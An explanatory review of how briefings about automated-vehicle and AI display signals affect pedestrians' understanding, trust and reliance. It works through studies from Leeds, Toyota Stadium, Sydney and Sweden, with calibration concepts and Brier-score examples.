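# Briefing Users on What Automation and AI Displays Mean: Effects on Trust and Prediction

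## What does it mean to brief users on a display, and what is calibrated trust?

Automated systems often show people signals about their own operation. A driverless car may have a light that comes on when it gives way to pedestrians, a dashboard icon may show whether steering assistance is active, and an AI system may put a percentage beside its answer. The meaning of these signals is not always obvious, so manufacturers, employers and researchers sometimes brief people on them. A briefing, which some researchers call pre-instruction, is any explanation, demonstration or practice with the signals that people receive before they use or encounter the system. It is meant to help people predict what the system will do and depend on it when it is right. A briefing may also simply make people trust the system more, which is a different result and sometimes harmful.

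In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) studied how pedestrians respond to a light signal on a driverless car. In a walk-in virtual-reality simulator at the University of Leeds, participants stood at the edge of a one-lane city road and decided whether to step out as a car came round the corner at 30 miles an hour and a band of white light around its body started to pulse. For one group, the band came on a second before the car began to brake, so for about 13 metres it was the only sign that the car would stop. Acting on the light gets a pedestrian across sooner, but puts them in front of a moving car if the light is wrong. The first time the light was false, 35% of the participants walked onto the road.

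### State, intent and confidence

The pulsing band is an external display, or external human-machine interface (eHMI), which presents lights, symbols or text on the outside of an automated vehicle for other road users. It shows an intent cue, a signal about what the system will do next. Other signals show what the system is doing now or how likely it is to be right.

By October 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had drafted a rule on cyan marker lamps for self-driving vehicles. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, the lamps would be optional, shine steadily, and come on only while the automated system is driving and no human has to watch the road. Because such a lamp is a pure state signal, a pedestrian could learn from it what is driving the car, but not whether the car will stop.

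Designers do not always distinguish state from intent. Google's *Pedestrian notifications* (2015), a patent on signals for self-driving cars, covers telling pedestrians "what the vehicle is going to or is currently doing". The difference matters to pedestrians because a state signal is right or wrong at the moment it shows, while an intent signal can be right when it comes on and wrong two seconds later if the car reacts to something new.

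Some signals fall between the two. Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, put the Japanese message "UGOKIMASEN" behind the windscreen of a car that appeared to have no driver. It means roughly that the car is not moving, and they intended it to convey both that the car was stopped and that it would stay stopped. They chose it partly because it is vague. Without an explanation, a pedestrian might conclude that the car has broken down and needs help.

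Finally, a confidence cue is a number, colour or wording that shows how likely the system is to be right. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people come to depend on machines, describes a detection experiment in which the brightness of each source of information showed how reliable it was. Participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. The pulsing band gives no such information, because it looks the same whether the car's sensors have a clear view or a poor one. A confidence cue can also be wrong, as when a system shows 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time.

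### What a briefing can convey

A briefing on any of these signals can contain up to five things. For a yielding light like the one in the Leeds simulator, they might look like this.

| Content of the briefing | Example for a yielding light |
|---|---|
| What the signal means | The lit band means that the car is giving way. |
| When it appears | It comes on about a second before the car brakes. |
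| What it does not mean | The car may be stopping for someone else, and the light is no promise about other traffic. |
| How often it is wrong | In about 5 of every 100 encounters with the light on, the car does not yield. |
| What to check it against | See whether the car is slowing down before you step out. |

The third item is easy to overlook. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that when a car stops for another pedestrian or an object further down the road, the person watching experiences something like a failure, even though the equipment is working properly.

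Actual briefings tend to cover only the first two items, meaning and timing. Liu and Hirayama gave their participants a written document with five points: the message appears when the car has detected the pedestrian and stopped; it means that the car does not move; it blinks twice once the pedestrian has crossed; the blinking means that the car is about to leave; and the display then goes off and the car departs. Participants then saw a demonstration and could ask questions. Although Liu and Hirayama also wanted pedestrians to understand the system's functional limitations, none of the five points includes an error rate or anything to check. The omission did no harm in their experiment, because a hidden human driver controlled the car and the message was always true, but it would matter more on a public road. They also deliberately kept instructions such as "You go first" off the display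 so that the decision, and the liability for it, would stay with the pedestrian. That is reasonable, but a pedestrian who knows only what the message means and when it appears has little information for making that decision.

Lee and See's review sorts the information on which trust rests into three types: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They recommend teaching operators the automation's expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour, its intended use and how different situations affect what it can do. A briefing on meaning and timing supplies some process information but no performance information.

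### Understanding, trusting and relying

If a briefing works, it does so by changing a person's mental model, the idea of how a system behaves that the person uses to predict it. In the account that Liu and Hirayama adopt, a pedestrian first perceives the car and its display, then comprehends the car's state and intention, then projects what the car will do. People can get one of the last two steps right and the other wrong. Comprehending a signal means knowing what its designers intend by it, whether or not the signal is correct on this occasion. A pedestrian can know that a light band stands for yielding and still wrongly predict what the car will do in the next three seconds. Another pedestrian who has never heard of light bands may predict the car's behavior very well by watching its speed.

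Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does in response to the signal, such as stepping off the kerb. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but use it anyway because they lack confidence in their own skill. Higher trust ratings after a briefing therefore do not show how the briefing affected reliance, or whether that reliance was wise. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and the same advice applies to anyone who writes a briefing.

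The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. They trace much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Lee and See give an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

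These terms need some adjustment for pedestrians, who have no switch to operate. Kaleefathullah and colleagues define misuse as entering the road because one follows the display uncritically. By that definition, a pedestrian can misuse the display at every crossing and come to no harm, as long as the display is right. In the stricter sense, over-reliance means acting on the display when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. An experiment can therefore reveal over-reliance in this sense only if it includes failure trials, in which the experimenters deliberately make the display wrong.

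*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) distinguishes overtrust from over-reliance, following research on driver assistance. Overtrust is an unrealistic assessment of the situation, while over-reliance is a poor decision to act, which may result from overtrust, workload or inattention to the surroundings. A briefing can correct a mistaken belief, but it helps less when the person is busy. Work on AI now uses the same vocabulary. For example, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats appropriate reliance on AI agents as a problem of calibration.

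### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. On their graph of trust against capability, calibrated trust lies along the diagonal.

Resolution is how precisely differences in a person's trust match differences in capability. If one yielding light is right 99% of the time and another 60%, but a pedestrian trusts both about equally, resolution is poor. The idea also applies to a single light that is dependable in some encounters and undependable in others.

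Specificity concerns what a person's trust applies to. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts particular parts or modes of a system to different degrees. Holländer and colleagues allowed for this by asking participants separately about their trust in the car's display and their confidence in the car. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, and low when trust reflects only long-term changes. For example, a pedestrian who trusts the light less in heavy rain shows high temporal specificity, if rain does degrade the sensors.

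*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance, so that users neither misuse nor disuse the system. This description is right only if trust matches performance case by case, because trust can match a system's average performance exactly and still help users very little in deciding what to do.

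### A worked example

Suppose a car's yielding light comes on in 100 encounters and the car yields in 95 of them. Three pedestrians, each given a different briefing, predict in each encounter how likely the car is to yield.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a standard way to grade such predictions. For each encounter, take the probability *p* that the person gave to yielding and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the car yielded and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average the squares over all *N* encounters:

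Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better. Someone who answers "50%" every time scores 0.25.

| The pedestrian | Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows only what the light means | 1 every time | 95 × 0² + 5 × 1² = 5 | 0.05 |
| knows that it is right 95% of the time | 0.95 every time | 95 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95² = 0.2375 + 4.5125 = 4.75 | 0.0475 |
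| also watches for braking, and spots four of the five failures with no false alarms | 0 in four encounters, 1 in the other 96 | 95 × 0² + 1 × 1² + 4 × 0² = 1 | 0.01 |

The error rate brought the score down by 0.0025. The habit of looking for braking brought it down by a further 0.0375, fifteen times as much. (If the third pedestrian allowed for the one failure that slips through, and predicted 95/96 instead of 1, the score would be 0.0099.)

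If a person gives the same prediction *q* every time, the score is (*q* − 0.95)² + 0.0475. The first term is the penalty for poor calibration, and knowing the true rate removes it entirely. The second term, which is 0.95 × 0.05, is the same whatever the person believes about the average. To score below it, a person must give different predictions in different encounters, which requires a cue that separates the encounters in which the light is right from those in which it is wrong. In Lee and See's terms, the second pedestrian has good calibration and no resolution.

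The first term depends on how far people's assumptions are from the truth. If the light were right only 60% of the time, a pedestrian who assumed it was always right would score 0.40, and one who knew the rate would score 0.24. Stating the rate alone is well worth doing for a signal that unreliable, but it adds little when the signal is nearly always right and people already assume so.

Decisions also depend on stakes, which the Brier score leaves out. At 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 that the car will yield. Being hit is surely more than 19 times as bad as waiting needlessly, so a pedestrian who knows only the light and its average rate should never step out because of it. Waiting every time avoids all five failures but makes the light useless. A pedestrian who hears the rate and steps out anyway meets all five. The third pedestrian avoids four, but one failure in 96 is still too risky with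 a moving car, and a sensible person might wait until it has almost stopped.

However, pedestrians who follow a briefing to check the light against the car's movement lose some of the display's benefit. In the Leeds simulator, the early light came on before the car visibly braked, so a pedestrian who waited to see braking would give up the head start that the light provided.

Telling people an average error rate may still help indirectly, by giving them a reason to look for a better cue. Lee and See describe a study of pilots using a display that predicted aircraft movements but was only partly reliable. Pilots who knew about its limited reliability adjusted their trust and divided their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data, which they could check just as the pedestrian can check the car's speed.

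## Does a briefing help pedestrians understand an automated vehicle's signals?

A short briefing can teach pedestrians what an unfamiliar signal on a car means. In one small Swedish experiment, none of the nine participants could interpret a new set of lights at first sight, but nearly all could after an explanation and a demonstration. There is much less evidence that briefed pedestrians predict the car better. The experiments mostly asked people how easy the car was to predict rather than testing their predictions, and the clearest improvements come from a study without a control group.

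### The Toyota Stadium experiment

The most detailed test of a briefing used the "UGOKIMASEN" message. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe first reported the test in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021). Liu and Hirayama later reanalysed the ratings and added measurements of how people walked.

Thirty-two people aged 23 to 68 took part, on a closed-off floor of the car park at Toyota Stadium in Japan. They imagined that they had parked at a shopping centre and had to cross a lane to reach the lift. As they crossed, a Toyota Prius approached at about 4 km/h, which is walking pace. The car had its real steering wheel on the left, where mirror film hid the driver, and a dummy wheel on the right, where Japanese drivers normally sit. Each participant met the car 20 times, five times in each of four conditions, always in this order:

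1. An actor sat at the dummy wheel, stopped for the participant and waved them across.
2. The right-hand seat was empty and the car had no display.
3. The seat was empty and the display showed its message, which nobody had explained.
4. The same car and display appeared again, after the briefing by document and demonstration.

After every crossing, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale. The table shows how much their answers changed with the display (condition 2 to condition 3) and then with the briefing (condition 3 to condition 4). The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect.

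| Rating | Change with the display | Change with the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Intention easy to understand | up 0.64 (*p* = 0.030) | up 0.44 (*p* = 0.037) |
| Behaviour easy to predict | up 0.54 (*p* = 0.034) | up 0.60 (*p* = 0.005) |
| Car seemed dangerous | down 0.56 (*p* = 0.021) | down 0.33 (*p* = 0.021) |
| Trust in the car | up 0.69 (*p* = 0.006) | up 0.23 (*p* = 0.132) |
| Relief while crossing | up 0.54 (*p* = 0.032) | up 0.46 (*p* = 0.015) |
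| Hesitation | down 0.65 (*p* = 0.008) | down 0.16 (*p* = 0.228) |

The unexplained display improved all six ratings. The briefing made the car even easier to understand and predict, but did not significantly change trust or hesitation. The briefing's largest effect was on ease of prediction. Liu and colleagues report that participants strongly agreed that the car was easy to predict in 18% of crossings without the display, 43% with the unexplained display and 61% after the briefing, compared with 56% for the car with a visible driver.

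The briefing appeared to work, but participants' answers to the prediction question, "Was it easy to predict the behavior of the car?", don't show whether their predictions were correct. Participants also had little to predict, because the experimenters had told them at the outset that the car would stop before the line, and they had seen it do so 15 times in a row before the briefing. Someone who predicted a stop with complete confidence at every crossing would have had a perfect Brier score both before and after the briefing.

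The briefing did add some information about timing by explaining that two blinks meant the car was about to leave. Before that, a pedestrian might have wondered how long the car would wait. But the display blinked only after the person had finished crossing, and the car never left early. The experiment therefore shows that, after the briefing, people were more confident about predicting a car that already behaved in a completely consistent way.

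### Was it the briefing or the practice?

Because the order never changed, the briefed crossings were always the last five of 20. Any improvement from practice, such as getting used to an empty driver's seat, would look like an effect of the briefing. Liu and Hirayama chose this order because people cannot unlearn a briefing, and because those who saw the display first might have thought it was broken when it was later absent. They acknowledge that the order may have affected the results. A second group that made the last five crossings without a briefing would have shown how much of the change was due to practice.

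The demonstration adds to the problem because participants stood at the roadside and watched the display go through its cycle, which gave them extra exposure as well as an explanation. They may also have felt some pressure to be agreeable, since it would be slightly awkward to say that the car is still hard to understand just after a researcher has explained its message, answered questions and checked that they understand.

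Liu and Hirayama argue from the walking speeds that neither learning nor fatigue affected the way people crossed. They measured speed on video, in pixels per second, from one second before the car stopped to three seconds after. The average was 300.6 with the visible driver, 294.8 without a display, 295.7 with the unexplained display and 280.7 after the briefing. Between consecutive conditions, only the last change, a drop of about 5%, was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025). They rule out fatigue because the first and last conditions did not differ significantly. But that difference was 19.9 pixels per second, larger than the 15.0 they attribute to the briefing, and it narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.066). People may therefore have slowed gradually over the 20 crossings. The tests also seem to include only 16 participants, judging by their degrees of freedom, although the camera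 successfully recorded 27.

Slower walking is hard to interpret. Liu and Hirayama think that briefed participants were relaxed because they knew that the car would stay stopped and that there was no driver to inconvenience. Participants may instead have been waiting for the message to come on. They were already walking more slowly a second before the car stopped, when the display was still dark, so the message cannot have caused that part of the change. Walking more slowly also keeps a pedestrian in front of the car for longer, which is harmless only if the car waits.

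Their second hypothesis was that the briefing would make walking more consistent. They cite the standard deviation of walking speed, which was lowest after the briefing at most of the moments they measured. The figures at two of those moments suggest that practice also contributed.

| Condition, in order | 0.4 seconds before the car stopped | As the car stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Visible driver | 103.8 | 128.6 |
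| No display | 95.6 | 123.8 |
| Display, unexplained | 88.1 | 120.8 |
| Display, after the briefing | 82.2 | 105.8 |

In the first column, the spread shrinks by a similar amount from each condition to the next, and most of the fall comes before the briefing, which looks like an effect of practice. In the second column, the last step is much larger than the others, so the briefing may have had an effect beyond practice. But between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds after the car stopped, speeds varied more after the briefing than before it. The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed at best, although Liu and Hirayama consider it confirmed.

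### Two readings of the trust ratings

The two papers on this experiment draw different conclusions about trust. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' trust ratings for the driverless car and the human-driven car after the briefing, and concluded that participants trusted the two "at the same level". The later paper reports the same comparison but also compares trust before and after the briefing, which matters more here, and finds no significant change.

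Before the briefing, trust in the car with the unexplained display was significantly below trust in the human-driven car (effect size 0.42, *p* = 0.022). After the briefing, the gap was smaller and no longer significant (0.18, *p* = 0.227), but the change in trust was itself not significant. The best estimate is that the briefing closed about half of the gap, but with 32 people the data are also compatible with no effect on trust. They also do not show that trust reached the human-driven car's level, because a real difference can fail to reach significance.

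The first paper's statistics also have a problem. Its percentages are shares of crossings, 160 in each condition, and it compares the conditions with a test meant for separate groups of people. It therefore appears to treat five ratings from one person as ratings from five people. One person's ratings tend to be similar, so this makes the results look more certain than they are. The test also ignores that the same people rated every condition, which usually makes results look less certain than they are, so the net error is hard to guess.

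Liu and Hirayama's reanalysis used a test for repeated ratings, with degrees of freedom that correspond to 32 people. The *p*-value for the display's effect on ease of understanding rose from < 0.001 in the first paper to 0.030 in the second. The *p*-values for the briefing's effects stayed below the thresholds first reported, at 0.037 for ease of understanding (first reported as < 0.05) and 0.005 for ease of prediction (first reported as < 0.01). The main before-and-after results do not depend on the flaw in the first analysis.

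The briefing may still have increased trust. The trust result comes from a single question, and the ratings of danger and relief, which are close to trust in meaning, both improved significantly. A pedestrian who feels more relief and less danger in front of a car probably trusts it more, even if their answer to the trust question doesn't show it.

### A randomised comparison

A stronger design randomly assigns people to receive the briefing or not. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, a virtual reality study with 32 people at the University of Sydney. Participants wore a headset and physically walked across a simulated two-lane street to reach a bus stop. An automated car in the near lane always gave way. The next vehicle in the far lane could be an automated car that stopped, a human-driven car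 that stopped, or one that kept going.

Each participant crossed under three display conditions, in varying order. In one, the cars had no display. In another, each automated car that stopped projected a green zebra crossing onto the road, regardless of traffic in the other lane. In the third, which Tran and colleagues call interconnected, the cars shared information, and one of them projected a crossing for the whole street. This crossing was red while the far lane was risky and turned green once both lanes were safe. A Wi-Fi symbol showed that the cars were connected.

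Three days before the experiment, all participants received an email about the light band on the cars, and half also received an explanation of the interconnected displays. On the day of the experiment, the researchers asked participants to explain the material back. The experiment therefore compares a longer briefing with a shorter one and has no unbriefed group.

There were 29 collisions in 288 crossings, all in the far lane. The group without the extra briefing had 16 and the group with it had 13. This difference could easily be due to chance, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 71% of the time if each collision were equally likely to fall in either group.

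The causes of the collisions suggest why this briefing could not have made much difference. After each collision, Tran and colleagues asked the participant what had gone wrong. Thirteen collisions came from misjudging distance or time, partly because of the headset's limits. In ten, participants had assumed that the vehicles, particularly the automated ones, would stop or slow down for them. Three came from rashness or an unwillingness to hurry. Only three came from misreading a display, so even a perfect explanation of the displays could have prevented only about a tenth of the collisions. A briefing that corrected the belief that automated cars always stop would have addressed a more common cause.

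The three misreadings all involved the green crossing from the unconnected cars. Two participants without the extra briefing thought it meant the whole street was safe, but it covered only the near lane. The extra briefing misled the third, who correctly learned from it that some cars take the other lane into account before they show green, but then assumed that all cars did. The same mistake could easily happen on real roads if manufacturers use similar-looking signals that follow different rules, which is a reason for a briefing to state which vehicles it covers.

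In the interviews afterwards, the extra briefing did seem to have helped with the Wi-Fi symbol. Tran and colleagues count 11 instances of uncertainty about it in the group that had no explanation and list none in the briefed group. The red crossing was harder to teach. The researchers meant it to signal that pedestrians could cross with extra care, and 10 briefed participants took it as a reminder to be vigilant, compared with two in the other group. But eight briefed participants still found the colour confusing, and one called the reaction to red "a deeply ingrained response". It may be easier to teach people a symbol that has no existing meaning in traffic than to change the meaning of a colour they already obey.

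These interview counts are only a rough guide. One researcher coded all the briefed group's interviews and another coded all the other group's, with six from each group coded twice, so some differences between the groups may reflect differences between the coders. At least one figure cannot be a number of people, because it gives 22 participants in a group of 16.

### Does knowledge deflate false confidence?

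Surprisingly, in the questionnaires, the group with the extra briefing rated the automated vehicles 0.24 points lower on a scale of how understandable and predictable they were (*p* = 0.024). Tran and colleagues suggest that participants without the briefing relied on intuition and were overconfident, while the briefed participants knew enough to see the complications. If so, the lower rating is a good result, because the briefing brought people's confidence closer to what they knew.

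The explanation is plausible, but the rest of their data give it little support. The extra briefing was about interconnected displays, so it should have affected ratings most where such displays appeared, or perhaps where the green crossing gave only part of the information. But the difference between the groups did not vary significantly across the three conditions (*p* = 0.562), one of which had no displays. A modest variation could have gone undetected with 16 people in each group, and reading about complicated traffic may make people less sure of themselves in general, but neither possibility is evidence for the explanation.

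Participants without the briefing did not always show false confidence, either. Nine of the comments about the Wi-Fi symbol came from people who said they had no idea what it meant, so they were aware of their own ignorance. The two who walked into the far lane because of the green crossing fit the explanation better. If the briefing had made participants more realistic about what they knew, they should probably also have crossed more carefully, but the collision figures show no clear sign of this.

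At least two other explanations fit about as well. One is that the briefing created expectations that the cars then did not meet. Some briefed participants reasoned that if the cars were in contact, a car in the far lane should also stop once the near one had. When it drove on, three of them expressed doubts about the connection. On this account, they found the vehicles less predictable because they had drawn a wrong conclusion from the briefing, rather than because it had removed a false confidence. However, this applies mainly to the interconnected display, so it also doesn't easily explain why the ratings were lower everywhere.

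The other explanation is chance. Tran and colleagues compared the groups on five ratings: workload, perceived safety and three aspects of trust. Even if the briefing had no effect, five independent comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. A standard correction for five comparisons would require a value below 0.01, and the lowest here was 0.024. The groups did not differ significantly in general trust (*p* = 0.803) or in reliability and competence (*p* = 0.227), so the paper's closing remark that prior knowledge appeared to diminish trust measures rests only on the scale that produced the 0.024.

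Ratings of how understandable a car seems cannot show whether a briefing removes false confidence or merely unsettles people. A better test would be to ask participants at each crossing how likely the far-lane vehicle was to stop, then score their answers against what it did. If the briefing removes false confidence, unbriefed people should give extreme probabilities and often be wrong, while briefed people should give more moderate ones and have better Brier scores. If it merely unsettles people, their probabilities should become more moderate but their scores should not improve.

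The same problem makes it hard to compare the experiments in Toyota and Sydney, where ratings of understanding moved in opposite directions after a briefing. The Japanese participants watched a demonstration immediately before they crossed, and the car always did exactly what the briefing had described. The Australian participants read about a more complicated system three days earlier and then met vehicles that did not all behave alike. Tran and colleagues suspect that reading left a gap between theory and practice. Quite possibly, both groups rated their experience accurately and the simpler system was easier to understand.

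### Learning from exposure alone

Pedestrians might also learn what a signal means by seeing it repeatedly. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, note that at crossings without traffic lights, people are thought to judge whether a vehicle will yield mostly from cues such as deceleration, and less from hand gestures or flashing lights. In principle, someone who repeatedly sees a light come on as the car slows down can work out the connection. Liu and Hirayama object that this takes time and that pedestrians may be at risk while they are still learning.

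In *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) studied the effect of repetition. They showed 20 students 108 still images of a street with one driverless car, 9 or 20 metres away, and asked them to decide quickly whether it was safe to cross. In 96 of the images, a sign on the car's roof showed words or a symbol on a red or green background. Some signs gave advice, such as "Cross", and others described what the car was doing, such as "Slowing". The students practised on five images without a sign, worked through the rest, and then explained what they thought each sign meant.

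Over the session the students made fewer errors and decided faster, which Hochman and colleagues describe as learning. But the researchers counted a decision as an error when it disagreed with the sign, which happened 25% of the time. The students could not learn whether the signs were true, because a still image never shows what the car does next. Twenty images, all with green signs, had error rates of 45% or more, and in 18 of them the car was close. A student who won't trust a sign they have never seen before enough to step in front of a car 9 metres away is arguably making the right decision.

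Errors probably fell both because the students learned what the signs meant and because they became more willing to obey them. Errors fell similarly for words and symbols, which is some evidence of greater willingness, since a student who can read "Cross" has little to learn about what it means. If repetition made the students follow the written advice more often, they came to rely on it more without any evidence that it was reliable. An increase in agreement with a display is therefore a poor measure of understanding, whether it follows exposure or a briefing.

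The symbols were unclear enough that an explanation could have helped. The symbol for a slowing car produced the most errors and the lowest comprehension rating, 3.6 out of 10, after the students had seen it repeatedly. Words produced fewer errors than symbols on signs that described the car's state, but the choice made no difference on signs that gave advice. How much a briefing can help therefore depends partly on the signal, and a designer who chooses clear words may have less to explain.

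The Swedish experiments provide better evidence that an explanation teaches people what the signals mean, because they directly tested how people interpreted them. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues fitted a strip of lights to the top of a Volvo's windscreen. A short lit section in the middle meant that the car was driving itself. The light spread outwards when the car was about to yield, pulsed slowly across the full width while the car waited, and shrank back to the middle when the car was about to drive off. As in Japan, a hidden person drove the car while someone at a dummy wheel read a newspaper.

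In the first experiment, eight of nine participants noticed the lights when the car first approached, but none could say what they were for. The researchers then explained the signals and demonstrated them in a second encounter. In the test that followed, all nine correctly interpreted the signals for yielding, waiting and driving off, and seven correctly interpreted the one for automated driving. The other two were confused about who was in control. Median confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 for each signal. There was no control group here either, but one more look at the lights probably would not have taken people from no understanding to almost complete understanding.

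The second experiment, in a car park, supports this. The 24 participants encountered the car three times with its lights on before anyone explained what the lights meant. Most noticed the lights, but only a few connected them with what the car was doing or about to do. After a few minutes of explanation, participants commonly remarked that the lights were easy to interpret. The explanation therefore helped more than three encounters with this abstract signal, but longer exposure might have worked as well. Neither experiment compared explanation and exposure over equal time.

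Habibovic and colleagues briefed everyone before the main measurements, so their results on perceived safety show how the lights affected people who understood them, but do not measure the effect of the briefing. As the automated car approached, the median rating was 3 out of 5 without the lights and 5 with them, and a car with an attentive driver was also rated 5. In the first experiment, three of the nine participants said they would start to cross before the car had fully stopped when the lights were on, compared with one participant when there were no lights.

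Some of these participants thought the lights meant more than the researchers intended. The yielding signal meant only that the car intended to yield to someone, but participants said that it "showed clearly it has noticed me" or that it was almost like eye contact with a driver. Several took the changing lights as a sign that the sensors were working. Participants could safely assume the car had noticed them in a car park with one pedestrian, but on a busy street it might be yielding to someone else.

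## What do briefed pedestrians do when the signal is wrong or ambiguous?

In the most informative experiment on this question, about a third of the pedestrians followed a car's yielding light and walked into its path, but the car did not stop. They all knew what the light meant, but their briefing had not mentioned that it could be wrong. A briefing that covers only the light's meaning also leaves people unprepared for ambiguous situations when the equipment works properly. The car may be yielding to someone else, the light may be off for reasons the pedestrian cannot see, or the car's movement may seem to contradict the display.

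### The Leeds failure trials

Kaleefathullah and colleagues recruited 60 students and university employees, aged 18 to 35, for their simulator experiment with the pulsing white band. Participants read in the consent form that the car was yielding whenever the light was on, and that it sometimes yielded with the light off. After five practice encounters, one of them with the light, each participant met the car 50 times. For half of the participants, the light normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the rest, a second after.

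The light came on in 18 of the first 36 encounters and was right every time. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 miles an hour and arrived a little under three seconds later. Twelve ordinary encounters followed, six of them with the light, and the 50th was another failure trial.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues excluded seven participants from the analysis because they had walked out in front of the car, or had already crossed, in more than 6 of the 18 encounters in which it did not yield. One had done so in 17. The researchers considered this unrealistic, since people do not walk under real cars. The 18 encounters included the two failure trials, so the exclusion rule was not completely independent of the result it affected. However, the researchers report that the results were generally the same with all 60 participants included.

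Of the remaining 53 people, 19 (36%, though the paper's abstract gives 35%) were on the road when the car passed in the first failure trial. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 49%. Some had walked more than a metre into the road, far enough for the car to hit them. Others stepped out, noticed that the car was not slowing and stepped back. The 36% excludes anyone who got back to the kerb in time, so the share who initially acted on the light was probably higher.

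In the ordinary encounters where the car did not yield, it moved in the same way as in the failures but without the light. Each participant had 12 of these encounters before the first failure, or 636 in total, and Kaleefathullah and colleagues found someone on the road in only four. The participants who remained in the analysis therefore stepped out during the failures because of the light, not because they were generally reckless.

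This was fairly reasonable given what they had read. The consent form stated a rule without exceptions, and 18 encounters had confirmed it. The task instructions did ask participants to decide "depending on the yielding behavior of the vehicle", but nobody had warned them that the light and the car's behaviour could disagree. Ratings of comprehension were high from the beginning, so participants understood the light but predicted the car's behaviour wrongly.

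### Early and late lights

The second failure produced a surprising difference between the two groups.

| | Light normally came on 1 second before braking | Light normally came on 1 second after braking began |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 28 | 25 |
| On the road at the first failure | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| On the road at the second failure | 0 | 5 (20%) |

Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to be more dangerous, because it encourages people to set off before they can see the car slow down. The two lights did not differ at the first failure, but the late light was worse at the second (*p* = 0.019). They suggest that people in the early group learned to wait a moment after the light came on and check for braking. The late group had less time to do this and still benefit from the light.

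This is plausible, and the early group did enter the road later after the first failure. But so did the late group, so both became more careful. The distance at which the false light came on may also have contributed. Going by the car's speed and braking rates, the early group normally saw the light come on at about 46 or 56 metres and the late group at about 21 or 31 metres. The false light came on at 38 metres, which gave the late group more room to cross than usual and the early group less. The distances were the same at the first failure, so they cannot explain the difference on their own, but may have mattered once people had become wary. The result is also fragile, since with two fewer people on the road in the late group the *p*-value would have been about 0.10. Kaleefathullah and colleagues say it needs replication.

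In both groups, trust fell sharply at each failure. On a scale of 1 to 10, average trust in the failure trials was between 1.64 and 2.38, and the average risk rating was between 7.79 and 8.88. Ratings returned almost to their previous level in the next encounters with a working light. The early group remained slightly less trusting than before (*p* < 0.001), while the change in the late group was not quite significant (*p* = 0.057).

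Kaleefathullah and colleagues conclude that pedestrians need education about what these displays can do, including that the light may be meant for someone else. This advice is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, because every participant received the same information about the light. The results show that knowing what the light means does not prevent over-reliance, but they leave open whether a warning would.

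### A smaller experiment in which nobody crossed

Holländer and colleagues found no dangerous over-reliance, but their experiment was too small to contradict the Leeds result. Eighteen people aged 18 to 80 wore a virtual-reality headset and encountered an automated car in 12 trials. The researchers had told participants that a green person on the car's display meant the car would stop, and that a yellow hand meant participants should wait. For nine participants, the display did not match the car's behavior in the ninth trial.

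Participants alternately saw a green person on a car that drove on or a yellow hand on a car that stopped. None of the nine crossed, but only four or five of them can have faced the first, dangerous combination. If each had a 36% chance of stepping out, as in Leeds, the probability that none would do so is about 11% for five people (0.64⁵) and about 17% for four. The result is therefore compatible with both a rate of zero and the rate in Leeds.

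The participants who saw a yellow hand on a stopped car could have crossed safely, but they waited and said it was because of the hand. This was also over-reliance, but it delayed them only a little. Those who saw the green person on a moving car disregarded the display. Both groups behaved as if they would cross only when the display and the car agreed, which is the habit a good briefing would teach. This may have been easier for them than for the people in Leeds because they took their time. On average, they stepped out about 13 seconds after the start of a trial, and a car that did not brake would have reached them less than five seconds after it appeared.

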